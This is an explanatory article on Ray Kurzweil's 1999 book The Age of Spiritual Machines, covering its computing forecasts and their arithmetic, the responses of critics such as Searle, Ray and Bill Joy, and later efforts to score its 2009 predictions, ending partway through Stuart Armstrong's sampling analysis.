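# Ray Kurzweil's The Age of Spiritual Machines and the record of its predictions

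## The 1999 book and how it arrived at its dates

Viking published *The Age of Spiritual Machines: When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence*, by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, in January 1999. In the book, Kurzweil predicts that a computer costing a few thousand dollars will match the raw speed of the human brain by about 2020, that machines will reach human-level AI (the ability to do the intellectual work that people can do) by about 2029, and that people and machines will have merged by 2099. He gave dates for these and a great many smaller predictions, so other people could later check them.

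Kurzweil was an inventor and entrepreneur before he began forecasting. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review and interview from March 1999, he had founded and sold four companies in twenty-five years. One of them, which he sold to Xerox, made a reading machine for blind people. Stevie Wonder was among its first customers, and their friendship led Kurzweil to music synthesizers. He had also developed speech recognition software. His earlier book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), had forecast that a worldwide information network would link tens of millions of people and that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

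Kurzweil returns to the chess match in the new book because he thinks machines will overtake people at other skills in the same way. Chess programs gained about 45 rating points a year. In 1990 Kasparov thought the programs of the day were feeble and felt safe. In Kurzweil's account, his mistake was to judge the programs by how well they played at the time and ignore how fast they were improving.

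The book has three parts. "Probing the Past" runs from the big bang to the early history of artificial intelligence. "Preparing the Present" covers building brains and bodies for machines and ends with a survey of 1999. "To Face the Future" has four chapters, titled 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil's opening note allows impatient readers to jump from the prologue straight to these last chapters, though they will miss the reasoning that produced the dates.

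### Why the pace should keep rising

Kurzweil's reasoning starts with the spacing of events in the history of life. After the earth formed, primitive cells took billions of years to appear. The basic body plans of animals came within hundreds of millions of years, the milestones of primate evolution within tens of millions, and those of upright, humanlike species within a few million. Technological advances followed, the first of them tens of thousands of years apart. By the 1990s, he writes, major changes took only a few years, and he gives the World Wide Web as an example.

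Kurzweil explains this acceleration by the way evolution keeps and reuses its results. DNA gave living things a protected record of earlier designs, from which new experiments could start. Toolmakers also kept records, first in the tools themselves, then in writing and finally in databases. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand; by 1999 they were using existing computers to design new ones. Each stage supplies the tools for the next, so the next arrives sooner. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. He writes on pages 29 and 30, "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up." He means that the interval between important events shrinks as order, which he defines as "information that fits a purpose", increases. Doubling the size of a phone book adds data but no order in this sense, while a simpler theory that explains more adds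 order and may use less data.

Stated this way, the law gives a direction but no rate, because order has no unit and someone has to decide which events count as important. Kurzweil uses a chart as a firmer basis for the book's dates.

Kurzweil's chart plots the price-performance of 49 computing machines built or designed between 1900 and 1998, measured as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The machines belong to five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, machines built from electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which carry many transistors on one chip. Each step up the chart's scale is a tenfold increase, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil fitted a curve that could bend up to four times, and it came out almost straight, with a slight upward bend. Price-performance doubled every three years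 at the start of the century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every year by the end of the century.

Moore's law covers only the last part of that line. Gordon Moore, later chairman of Intel, observed in 1965 that the area of a transistor on a chip was halving every year; in 1975 he revised the period, to two years by his own account. A two-year halving is consistent with Kurzweil's one-year doubling because smaller transistors also switch faster. Every two years the same money buys twice as many transistors, running at twice the speed, which is a fourfold gain in two years, or a doubling each year.

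Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by about 2020, when their insulating layers would be only a few atoms thick, but he expected computing power to keep growing. Relays, tubes and transistors had each continued that growth when progress in the previous technology slowed, so he reasoned that a sixth technology should do the same. His first candidate was the three-dimensional chip, with circuits stacked in thousands of layers. His others were carbon nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing.

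Kurzweil uses the law of accelerating returns to argue that the exponential growth seen across five successive computing technologies will continue. He acknowledges that such a pattern can break, as when rabbits in Australia multiply exponentially until they run out of food or meet a predator. He answers that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that never run out, the order it has already built up and the surrounding disorder, which supplies new variations. In his view, progress in a single skill levels off once a learner has mastered it, but a species that keeps inventing new skills never reaches a plateau. Only a catastrophe that destroyed the whole process could end it. A reader can accept every point on the chart and still reject the claim that these resources will never run out, because the chart only covers the years up to 1998. The forecasts for 2029 and 2099 depend on that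 claim, since both dates fall after the point at which Kurzweil himself expected Moore's law to end.

### What a thinking machine needs

Speed is only one of three ingredients that Kurzweil thinks an intelligent machine requires. Another is a set of methods, of which he favors recursion, neural nets, and genetic algorithms. Recursion means solving a problem with a procedure that calls on itself. A chess program, for example, considers a move, then the opponent's best reply, then its own best answer to that, applying the same rule at every level. A neural net, a program loosely modeled on brain cells, learns from examples by strengthening some connections and weakening others. A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection by generating many candidate solutions, keeping the better ones, combining and altering them, and repeating the process. All three methods are simple to write down but need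 a lot of computation, so in Kurzweil's scheme cheaper computing makes each of them more powerful without any new idea.

The last requirement is knowledge. People can type facts and rules into a machine by hand, but the work is tedious and the resulting systems break easily. Kurzweil expected machines to learn by reading instead. In the prologue he predicts that computers will read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the twenty-first century, and that their owners can then have them read all of the world's literature.

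Kurzweil looks to the brain for the overall design. Researchers could slice and digitize a preserved brain or, as instruments improved, scan a living one from outside, and then copy its circuits into a computer built to simulate neurons. He distinguishes between scanning brains to learn how they work in general and scanning one person's brain in enough detail to reproduce that person. The more detailed scan would permit uploading, or copying the pattern of a person's brain into a computer so that the person continues there. In the prologue, Kurzweil raises the puzzle of whether the person really would continue. The copy remembers growing up in Brooklyn, walking into a scanner and waking up in the machine. The original, still standing by the scanner, agrees that the copy has all the right memories but regards it as an impostor.

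### The brain in calculations per second

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil needed a figure for the brain. He builds it from three round numbers, and repeats the sum in an essay. The brain, writes Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, has about 100 billion neurons, each with an average of 1,000 connections to others. That makes 100 trillion connections, all working at once. Each performs about 200 calculations a second:

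10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

In words, this is 20 million billion. Neurons are far slower than electronic circuits, and the brain's power comes entirely from the number of connections operating at once. The Christian Science Monitor misprinted the figure as 20 billion, a million times too low. By that figure, the $1,000 personal computer that Kurzweil expected in 2009 would have had the computing power of fifty brains.

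Kurzweil then works out when a given sum will buy this much computing. He expects a supercomputer to reach this capacity in 2009 and a $4,000 device to match it in 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (Future and Cosmos, 2019) quotes the $4,000 forecast from page 203. By 2029, he expects $1,000 to buy the capacity of a thousand brains. All prices are in 1999 dollars. Converting the forecasts to a common price of $1,000 shows the growth they assume.

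| Year | Forecast | Calculations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $1,000 computer performs a trillion per second | 10¹² |
| 2019 | $4,000 device equals one brain | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2029 | $1,000 of computing equals 1,000 brains | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

In the book's predictions, price-performance rises by a factor of 4,000 between 2019 and 2029. That is almost twelve doublings (2¹² is 4,096) in 120 months, or about one every ten months. The predicted rise over the previous decade is a factor of 5,000, which works out at slightly under ten months per doubling.

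The book is inconsistent about the price, however. Its table of contents has a $1,000 device matching the brain in 2019, and in the chapter on building brains Kurzweil expects the same of a $1,000 personal computer "by around the year 2020". The $4,000 figure fits the rest of the forecast better, although the difference is only two doublings, or less than two years of progress. With the $1,000 figure, computing would double every eight and a half months before 2019 and every twelve months after it, whereas the law of accelerating returns predicts that growth will speed up.

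Kurzweil's use of round numbers has a limited effect on the date he predicted. If the brain performs a hundred times as many calculations as he supposed, computers would need between six and seven more doublings to match it. At ten months per doubling, they would match it about five and a half years later than he predicted. Kurzweil allowed for errors of about this size when he estimated that the computers of 1999 were roughly a million times simpler than the brain, "give or take one or two orders of magnitude".

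The forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time. If the trillion calculations per second expected for 2009 doubled every twelve months, the pace Kurzweil reported for the late 1990s, a brain's worth of computing would cost nearly $20,000 in 2019 instead of $4,000, and $1,000 would buy about fifty brains' worth in 2029 instead of a thousand. A two-month difference in the doubling time therefore changes the 2029 forecast by a factor of twenty. The slight upward bend in Kurzweil's chart gave some support for the faster doubling he assumed, but it is limited evidence for an assumption with such a large effect.

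### From a fast computer to an intelligent one

Kurzweil writes in the prologue that reaching the brain's capacity "will not automatically result in" a machine as flexible as a human mind. He considers the machine's content and its organization, which he calls the software of intelligence, just as important. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he remarked that many observers accepted his forecast that the hardware was about twenty years off, and that the software was more controversial. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he recalled that when the book came out, people had disputed whether the hardware would ever arrive. Three years later, he said, far fewer people disputed this, and the remaining doubts were about software.

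Kurzweil predicts that human-level AI will arrive about ten years after the hardware. He measures this by the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge converses by text with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is the machine. Kurzweil expects disputed reports in 2019 that machines have passed, and he expects machines to pass routinely by 2029.

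Kurzweil charted 49 machines, but he had no similar chart of programs to support the ten-year figure, and there is no unit in which to plot one. The closest he came to a timetable was telling The Christian Science Monitor that instruments able to scan an entire human brain would arrive between 2020 and 2025, and that by 2029 it would be possible to record every detail that matters to a person's thinking and recreate it in a computer. Those dates are also estimates. His case for 2029 therefore combines a hardware extrapolation, which anyone can redo by hand, with a judgement about how fast researchers will learn to use the machines. His experience as an engineer in speech and pattern recognition informed that judgement, but it does not have the precision of the hardware figures.

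Kurzweil expects that a machine that reaches the human level will "necessarily roar past it", because it can combine human understanding with the advantages computers already have: circuits at least a million times faster than neurons, a memory that holds billions of facts exactly, and the ability to pass what it has learned to another machine by copying. He later developed this idea into what he called the singularity, a predicted period of technological change so fast that life afterwards cannot be foreseen. The first chapter of the 1999 book uses the word in its physics sense, for the single point from which the universe began. The technological meaning gave his next book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), its title, and he dated the event to 2045. He still believed that software was needed as well as hardware. In a passage quoted by AI Impacts in *Kurzweil, The Singularity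 is Near*, he calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient".

### Molly and the spiritual machines

Kurzweil breaks up the exposition with dialogues in which a voice interrupts him, asks him to explain himself and teases him. At the end of the first chapter he asks who is speaking and learns that it is the reader. He replies that he is glad to have the reader's help "while there's still time to do something about it". The voice later turns out to belong to a young woman named Molly, who for most of the book raises the doubts a sensible newcomer might have. He jokingly invites her to put her head in his freezer when she wonders whether scanning a frozen brain is really feasible today.

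In the forecast chapters the two change places. Molly now lives in the year under discussion while Kurzweil stays in 1999, so he asks the questions and she describes her life. In one conversation she says she can see that someone called Jeremy is two blocks away and coming toward her. Kurzweil guesses at an embedded chip. She replies that it isn't exactly that: "You eat this stuff." It is a pleasant-tasting paste full of tiny computers, called trackers, that work their way into the body's cells. Kurzweil is predicting location sharing between acquaintances, a working product of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and a public willing to eat it. Molly's remarks are as much forecasts as the rest of these chapters, but because they are anecdotes, it is hard to know how common he expected her gadgets to be.

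The "spiritual machines" of the title are conscious machines, or at least machines that people take to be conscious. On page 151 Kurzweil describes a spiritual experience as one in which a person seems to rise above the ordinary limits of a mortal body and "to sense a deeper reality". He then treats consciousness itself as spiritual, so simply having experiences is enough. He expects the machines of this century to claim to be conscious and to have spiritual lives, and on page 153 he says they will go to houses of worship, meditate and pray.

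Kurzweil is confident that machines will claim to be conscious and that people will believe them, but he leaves open whether the claims will be true. After reviewing the main philosophical positions on consciousness, he concludes that each is insufficient alone but that all are correct together, and concedes that this view "makes little sense". When The Christian Science Monitor asked how anyone would decide the matter, he answered "We'll settle it politically", explaining that the machines would by then be cleverer than the people they had to convince.

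## Critics and followers of the book

The philosopher John Searle, of the University of California, Berkeley, did not think politics could settle whether machines are conscious. In "I Married a Computer", his review for The New York Review of Books of April 8, 1999, he granted all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power and assumed that machines would one day do everything the book describes. He argued that this would not show that the machines understood anything, and that anyone thinking of moving their mind into one should ask whether it would be conscious at all.

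### The chess room

Searle began with Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second and followed possible moves and replies to about twelve levels. IBM's team had written a function that scored each final position, low if the machine had lost its queen and high if it had taken the opponent's. Deep Blue carried these scores back through the earlier positions and chose the move that led to the highest. According to Searle, nothing else happened inside the machine. He argued that while Kasparov was looking at a chessboard, planning, and perhaps remembering earlier matches, Deep Blue was rearranging symbols that its programmers took to stand for pieces and moves but that could equally have stood for dance steps.

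He supported this with a version of his Chinese room argument, which he first published in 1980. In the original, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room full of Chinese symbols and answers written questions by following a program. In the review, Searle replaces Chinese with chess. A man who has never learned the game receives symbols and follows a rule book to determine which symbols to pass back. If the rules are good enough, he wins, and people outside conclude that he plays well, although he does not even know that there is a game. Searle concludes that if following the program gives the man no understanding of chess, it gives a computer none either.

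Searle then separates simulating a process from duplicating it. A programmer can model every step of digestion, but the model cannot digest a pizza. A computer model of the brain, he argues, likewise represents the processes that cause consciousness without causing it. He accepts that engineers might build an artificial brain from other materials, provided that it had the same power to cause consciousness as the biological one, but he denies that running a program is enough. Neural nets do not change the argument in his view, since a symbol-manipulating computer can carry out any computation that a neural net can.

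His other distinction is a more serious challenge to the book's use of calculations per second. A banknote has its chemistry regardless of what anyone thinks, but it is money only because people treat it as money. Searle argues that computation also depends on people in this way. A circuit has its voltages regardless, but it adds two and two only because people read its states as numbers. If he is right, calculations per second measure how useful a machine is to its owners, and a machine that performs as many as a brain need not have a mind.

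Kurzweil replied in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed on May 20, 1999, together with an answer from Searle. He complained that Searle had not addressed the book's main thesis, that engineers would learn how to organize their fast machines by studying the brain. He also argued that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only its central processing unit, and that any understanding belongs to the whole pattern of the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. Kurzweil compared the man to a brain cell: "I understand English, but none of my neurons do."

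He also objected to the scale of the story, arguing that a program able to converse convincingly would have to be as complex as a brain, so the man would need millions of years to follow it and the people outside would be long dead. The book's figures imply an even longer wait, since a man taking one step a second would need more than 600 million years to work through the 20 million billion calculations that Kurzweil attributes to one second of brain activity.

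Searle answered that he had never supposed anyone could do it. In his view, the man fails to understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, and the whole room fails too because the rule book and the notes don't give it a way. But a neuron has no way to do this either, and brains understand English. Searle responds that brains have causal powers beyond those of any program. Kurzweil's comparison shows that a part can lack what the whole has, so the man's failure to understand doesn't prove that the room fails, but the comparison doesn't show that the room understands either.

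They had a similar exchange about the pizza. Kurzweil wrote that a well-designed artificial stomach could digest it, and that he was proposing the same for the brain, a "functionally equivalent re-creation". He pointed to existing implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease. Searle thought the phrase obscured the problem, because a pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person in producing the right answer to a sum but does not have the person's conscious thoughts.

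Kurzweil assumes that a mind is a pattern of information processing, so anything that continues the pattern has that mind, and he treats lifelike behavior as good evidence of a mind. Searle assumes that consciousness is a physical effect, like digestion, which a simulation does not reproduce. But a simulation can reproduce some things, since a simulated calculator gives correct sums. The dispute is over whether experience is more like calculation or digestion, and neither man had an experiment to decide it. Searle conceded that he could not prove a computer unconscious, and Kurzweil conceded that subjective experience cannot be measured objectively.

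The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing the book in The New York Times on January 3, 1999, wrote that machines might one day behave just as people do while outsiders had no means of telling whether they had any inner experience. If they had none, uploading would let a person's mind "evaporate into thin air". Kurzweil's own puzzle about the man at the scanner involves two people who disagree over which of them is the real one, but in McGinn's case the copy may not be conscious at all. It would still remember Brooklyn and reassure its family, who could never discover the mistake. Much of the book does not depend on whether machines are conscious, since a machine could pass the Turing test in 2029 without being conscious.

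McGinn also called the Chinese room argument devastating. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, answered that computer scientists find the argument absurd, because a person would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work to produce one second of intelligent conversation. Searle's reply to Kurzweil meets this objection on logical grounds. But readers are persuaded by imagining themselves in the room and noticing that they understand nothing, and nobody can imagine a task of that size well enough to trust the result.

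Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, attacked the book's scholarship in Science on April 30, 1999. The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* quotes her as saying that the book's mistakes in history and philosophy inspire "little confidence in his imaginings about the future". Searle's review includes a mistake that affects the argument, Kurzweil's misstatement of the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis holds, roughly, that a simple kind of computer called a Turing machine can solve any problem that has an algorithmic solution. Kurzweil presents it as holding that every problem a human being can solve reduces to algorithms, and concludes from this that human and machine intelligence are essentially equivalent. The actual thesis doesn't address whether everything people do is algorithmic, so it doesn't support his conclusion. Errors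 like this weaken the book's philosophy more than its price-performance chart, which depends on the data.

### Are We Spiritual Machines?

Searle had debated Kurzweil before the book came out, at Telecosm, a conference that the technology writer George Gilder held at Lake Tahoe in the autumn of 1998. The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, who moderated the discussion of the forthcoming book, recalls it in Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021). In 2002 the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank known for promoting intelligent design, published a collection that grew out of the debate, *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI*. Strong AI is Searle's name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind.

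Jay Richards, a fellow of the institute with a doctorate in philosophy and theology, edited the volume, according to ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat*, a discussion of the book with Kurzweil, Richards and Dembski. Gilder and Richards wrote the introduction. Kurzweil set out his position, four critics answered it, and he then replied to each. Searle's contribution was his review. The biologist Michael Denton argued that machines are a poor model for life because the parts of an organism shape one another in a way that the parts of a machine do not. Dembski objected on religious grounds. He explains in *The Primacy of the First Person* that his chapter was a shortened version of *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, an essay he had written for the magazine First Things. In that essay, he contrasts older materialists, who accepted that human hopes end at death, with newer ones like Kurzweil, who want the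 benefits of religious experience as well.

The remaining critic, the University of Oklahoma zoologist Thomas Ray, raised an objection that would hold even if Searle were wrong about consciousness. In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, Ray called it a fallacy to plan to make an intelligent machine by copying a human brain into a computer. Brains work by chemistry. Their cells release packets of neurotransmitter at precise points, while hormones arrive through the blood and nitric oxide gas spreads through the tissue. Kurzweil had written that much of a neuron's structure only keeps the cell alive and is not directly involved in handling information. Ray denied that anyone could separate the two functions, because the membrane that holds a neuron together also carries its signals.

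Ray distinguished three achievements that he thought people confused: computing power equal to a brain's, performance equal to a person's, and thinking that resembles a person's. He accepted that computers would someday have the power. He was not confident that they would match human performance, because chips had become more powerful by packing in more components rather than through exponentially more complex designs. The largest programs already had tens of millions of lines, and he doubted that people could manage hundreds of millions. He saw no evidence that anyone would ever write intelligent software.

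If a digital intelligence did appear, Ray expected it to be alien. He asked readers to imagine robots that have never heard of carbon-based life and are given a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water. If asked to build a computer from it, their engineers might propose molecular switches, but they would never think of neurons. He suggested that people were just as poorly equipped to guess what intelligence in a computer would look like. He proposed letting programs evolve in reserves on the network, using idle processing time, but acknowledged that the programs researchers had evolved so far contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information.

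Ray's doubts about software apply to the weakest part of Kurzweil's timeline, the ten years it allows between brain-scale hardware and human-level AI. If intelligent machines are as alien as Ray describes, the Turing test would also be a poor milestone, since a very capable system might fail it simply by being unlike a person. He also found an inconsistency in Kurzweil's law of time and chaos, a broader principle that includes the law of accelerating returns. It holds that the time between important events lengthens as disorder increases and shortens as order increases. Kurzweil treats the growing diversity of species as an increase in order, but the growing diversity of cells in an embryo as an increase in disorder.

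In his response, "What Turing Fallacy?", Kurzweil proposed that engineers copy the brain's methods but not its materials. He argued that once researchers knew what a group of neurons did with its signals, a digital machine could do the same to whatever precision the task required. This is a fair answer to the objection from chemistry if the methods can be found. The book also relies on neural nets and genetic algorithms, which develop much of their own complexity. The number of lines of code a programmer can manage is therefore not a firm limit, but neither point shows that ten years would be enough.

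### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became the book's most famous opponent after speaking at the Lake Tahoe conference. In his April 2000 Wired essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he dates his unease to the day he met Kurzweil there. Joy was sitting with Searle in the hotel bar when Kurzweil came over and resumed his argument with Searle about whether people would merge with robots. Joy had always thought of conscious robots as science fiction, but now someone he respected was telling him that they were a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him a partial advance copy of the book.

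The passage that most troubled Joy describes two possible futures. In one, people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. Only on the next page did Joy learn that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy, who considered Kaczynski a murderer and believed he might have been a target himself, could not dismiss the reasoning. Kurzweil later explained that he had paid more attention to the dangers of technology in this book because critics had faulted his first for neglecting them.

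Joy's own argument concerns genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a pathogen or a molecule-sized robot that reproduces can spread far beyond where it was released. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large installations, which governments could watch. Joy feared that the new weapons would require only knowledge, putting them within reach of small groups. *Bill Joy At TED* (Danaylov, 2010) quotes his statement that "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". He meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them, and he cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents.

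Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agrees with Joy about what is feasible and says he often defends Joy against people who think the dangers are fanciful. They disagree about how much technology to give up. Kurzweil argues that nobody could abandon nanotechnology as a field, because it results from miniaturization across countless separate projects. He says a ban would deprive the sick of treatments and drive the work underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. He quotes Kaczynski in support, this time on why people can't keep the good parts of technology while discarding the bad.

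Kurzweil does accept what he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, had proposed that engineers renounce devices able to reproduce in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had designed a scheme in which replicating machines must fetch their instructions from a secure central server, which can withhold them. Kurzweil would add regulation, surveillance and technical defenses comparable to an immune system. As evidence that such defenses work, he cites computer viruses, whose damage he estimates at less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

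Kurzweil's example of computer viruses is weaker than he allows. Computer users can lose some machines to a new virus and repair the rest after somebody has analyzed it, whereas a lethal pathogen may kill many people in the meantime. Kurzweil acknowledges that computer viruses are rarely deadly and replies that a deadlier threat would bring a far more intense response, but a more intense response isn't necessarily faster. The treaties Joy cites are also an imperfect guide to whether countries would keep an agreement to limit research, because they restrict weapons, while most of the research he wanted to limit also promised medicines.

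### Later readers and *The Singularity Is Near*

On April 1, 2000, the month Joy's essay appeared, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought together Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec, Merkle and the astronomer Frank Drake for a symposium at Stanford. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* takes its title from the symposium. Later that year the Canadian rock band Our Lady Peace released *Spiritual Machines*, an album based on the book, with Kurzweil reading passages from it.

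Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is the clearest case of the book's influence among AI researchers. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that he had formed his expectations around 2001, after reading it. He took from it the idea that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, and reasoned that this would favor learning methods that could use them. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast for human-level AI was unchanged, with an average date of 2028 and a most likely date of 2025. In 2023 he still gave it a 50 percent chance by 2028. Legg's reasoning does not require anyone to copy a brain, but it starts from Kurzweil's premises, so the closeness of his 2028 to Kurzweil's 2029 is poor evidence that either man is right.

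In "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, distinguishes Kurzweil's idea from two others that are also called the singularity. He calls Kurzweil's view "accelerating change". It holds that technology follows smooth exponential curves, which allow a forecaster to date future inventions, and that people underestimate these curves because they expect the present pace to continue. The second school, which Yudkowsky associates with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can foresee what minds smarter than human ones will do. The third follows the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky observes that the bolder versions of these views contradict each other. If the future becomes unforeseeable once machines surpass people,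 Kurzweil cannot also describe life in 2099, seventy years after his date for human-level AI.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) combines the first two schools, with Vinge's word in the title and Kurzweil's curves underneath. Kurzweil kept 2029 as the year in which machines would pass the Turing test. He lowered his estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's functions from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and gave a separate figure of 10¹⁹ for uploading a particular person. The extra factor of a thousand represents about ten more doublings. The date of 2045 for the singularity was new, and it too comes from hardware. By then, he estimated, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing:

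10⁹ purchases of $1,000 × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

10¹⁰ people × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

One year's new machines would thus have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The calculation doesn't show why life would become unforeseeable at a billion rather than at some other multiple. A threshold of a million would have made the date ten doublings earlier.

Kurzweil also borrowed more from his critics than they did from him. He organized much of the 2005 book around genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the three technologies in Joy's essay, and he gave a chapter to objections. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, which reproduces part of that chapter, lists fourteen objections. The entries on failure rates, machine consciousness, theism and holism address the arguments of Ray, Searle, Dembski and Denton.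 To answer the criticism that software would never be complex enough, Kurzweil now estimated that the human genome, compressed to remove repetition, holds between 30 and 100 million bytes, so the design of the brain must fit into less than that. The estimate covers the instructions for growing a brain, but not the living cells that carry them out or the years of experience a brain needs before it can hold a conversation.

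## How the forecasts for 2009 and 2019 were scored

When 2009 ended, readers could check the first of the book's four forecast chapters. Kurzweil judged that at least 86 percent of its predictions had come true or soon would. Other people who scored his forecasts got figures between 7 percent and about half. Much of the disagreement is over what his sentences meant and how many predictions each one contained.

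### Five forecasts for 2009

The prediction "Individuals primarily use portable computers" is a clear success. Most computers were desktop machines when Kurzweil made it. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) cites sales figures from the research firm iSuppli showing that laptops overtook desktops worldwide in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million.

Another success, more important to the book's method, was Kurzweil's prediction that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second in 2009. By then, Nvidia's GTX 280 graphics card, which peaked at 0.9 trillion, cost about $500, leaving $500 for the rest of the machine. The peak figure overstates the card's speed on other work, because a graphics chip reaches its peak only on tasks it can split into many similar pieces, but the prediction was still close for a ten-year forecast of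 price-performance.

Kurzweil was wrong about dictation. He predicted that "the majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition", with software far more accurate than human transcribers, but people went on typing. He was also wrong about roads. He wrote that "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", while local roads would still be mostly conventional. The contrast implies that intelligent highways would be common by 2009, but no country had them.

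Kurzweil's forecast for wearable computers is harder to judge. He wrote that personal computers "are commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings" and other ornaments. As evidence, he cited iPods clipped to sleeves, health monitors woven into underwear, computers in hearing aids, and a travel jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. The hearing aids and monitors are better examples than the jacket, since a phone in a pocket is not embedded in clothing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie was willing to count anything with a microprocessor as a computer, but asked how many people carried the dozen networked computers that Kurzweil had also predicted. Kurzweil reached nearly a dozen by including the printer on the desk, and expected processors with several cores to raise the total.

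### Kurzweil's own scores

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the 2009 predictions that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108. IEEE Spectrum reports that he counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, his label for those he expected to come true within a few years of their date. Together these made 102 out of 108, or 94 percent. He counted three more as partly correct, two as about ten years off, and one, which he called tongue in cheek, as wrong.

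By October Kurzweil had divided the same chapter into 147 predictions and rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The entirely correct share fell from 82 to 78 percent.

One of the three predictions he marked wrong, from the passage on education, is that "most textual language is created by speaking". But he marked almost the same prediction, about speech recognition in the passage on computers, partly correct. Both versions add that keyboards still exist, so that doesn't explain the different grades.

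Kurzweil was also generous in marking some predictions correct. He had predicted that volunteers' idle computers, linked over the internet, would form virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain, which he put at 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations a second). He marked this correct, although the largest such network he cites, Folding@home, ran at 3.9 petaflops, less than a fifth of that. He also marked correct a forecast of "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" up to 2009. The American economy had grown by about 20 percent after inflation since 1999, but it shrank by 2.4 percent in 2009. Kurzweil justified the grade by pointing to the forecast's opening words, "Despite occasional corrections".

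The best test of the label "essentially correct" is Kurzweil's forecast that a single supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops in 2009. At the end of 2010, the fastest machine, China's Tianhe-1A, had about an eighth of that capacity. IBM's 20-petaflop Sequoia, then still being built, began operating in 2012. Kurzweil argues that he made his predictions by decade, and that his critics had said they were off by decades or centuries, or would never come true, rather than off by a few years.

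This is a fair defense of the supercomputer forecast. When capacity doubles every year, predicting a machine three years too early is the same error as predicting eight times too much power, and it is a small error over a decade. The defense works less well as a general rule because the dates matter. The chapter opens with "It is now 2009", and Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. Rennie pointed out that a company that had planned products around automatic chauffeurs or widespread speech translation could by then be in trouble. The label also depends on a new forecast. In 2010 Kurzweil could point to Sequoia under construction, but for some of the other eleven predictions he had only a trend.

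His complaint about selection is stronger. The chapter makes more than a hundred predictions, and critics who pick seven failures have not measured its accuracy, which requires scoring every prediction or a random sample.

### Armstrong and the volunteers

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter, drew ten at random and judged them himself. He gave credit for anything that had happened by the end of 2011. Five leaned true, four leaned false, and he could not classify the remaining one.

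Ten paragraphs are a small sample, so Armstrong calculated how far they could mislead. He started by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, then adjusted for the ten verdicts, counting the unclassifiable paragraph as equally likely to be true or false. If *p* is the share of Kurzweil's paragraphs that came true, the probability of each value of *p* is then proportional to

p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + p⁶(1 − p)⁴

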